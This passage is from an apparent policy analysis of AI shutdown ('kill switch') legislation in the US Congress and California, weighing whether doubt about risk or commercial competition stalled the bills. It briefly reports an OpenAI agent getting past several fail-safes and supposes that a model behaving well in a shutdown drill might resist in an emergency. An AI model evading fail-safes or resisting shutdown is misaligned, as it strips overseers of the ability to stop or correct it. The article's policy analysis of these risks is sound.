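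Disruption is the most practical worry. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security expects small firms to suffer most, because they often depend on a single model. Lieu's bill would have the department consider the danger to critical infrastructure and a graduated response, which might mean slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving its users to an earlier version. Hospitals and banks would still need their own plans. A survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks found that 79 percent of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security products, so the figure may be somewhat high.

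Guccione replies to the critics that a kill switch would set a minimum emergency standard that developers have to meet, though it would not make AI secure by itself. Barlet worries about triggers but thinks clear rules could make organisations more willing to adopt AI.

Finally, a company's switch may not work. OpenAI presumably believed it could stop its agents before one got past several fail-safes. Lieu's bill would require developers to "maintain a technical capability" but leave it to the department's rules whether anyone tests it. California's panel would make developers demonstrate theirs, which is better evidence, although a model that behaves well in a drill might still resist in an emergency.

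### Doubt and competition after July

Newsom's case best fits the explanation that doubt about the risk held lawmakers back. When he vetoed SB 1047 and its shutdown duty in 2024, he asked for rules based on empirical evidence about AI systems and their capabilities. In 2026 his office recommended a stricter duty and a state power to order a halt, citing the incidents as the reason. That is consistent with his having waited for evidence. But he was also about to leave office, CalMatters reports that he is widely expected to run for president, and recommending a law carries less political risk for a governor than signing one.

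In a post on 14 September, two months after the attack, President Trump instead called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". He also argued that strong regulation would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy". The post is consistent with both explanations, but it shows that he did not find the evidence hard to dismiss, which matters because a federal bill needs his signature more than anyone else's.

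The drafting dates further weaken the doubt explanation. The Hawley–Blumenthal definition, Lieu's text, the FRONTIER Act's predecessor and Anthropic's framework all came before the disclosures, so their sponsors evidently did not need the incidents to take the risk seriously. After July, more legislators put their names to such bills, and they did so more quickly. Even Cruz, who had chaired the Senate Commerce Committee under the Republican majority, told reporters in November that he hoped both parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

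The bills stalled, as the competition explanation predicts, but Congress had other reasons to be slow. The House had one working week left in September before its election break, and Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI legislation could not be rushed. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged the chance to act before the midterms essentially gone. Paul made the most detailed objection on record, which concerned breadth and ignorance. Commercial interests are easier to see in the terms of the proposals, such as the FRONTIER Act's original pre-emption clause and Anthropic's high threshold, than in any recorded refusal to consider the proposals.

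The new Congress will meet in January with Democratic majorities in both chambers, but the president will be the same and could still veto a federal bill. California offers a cleaner comparison with 2025 because its legislature will again have a shutdown proposal to amend. This time the governor-elect has promised to sign one, and new incidents have occurred since the last proposal was dropped.
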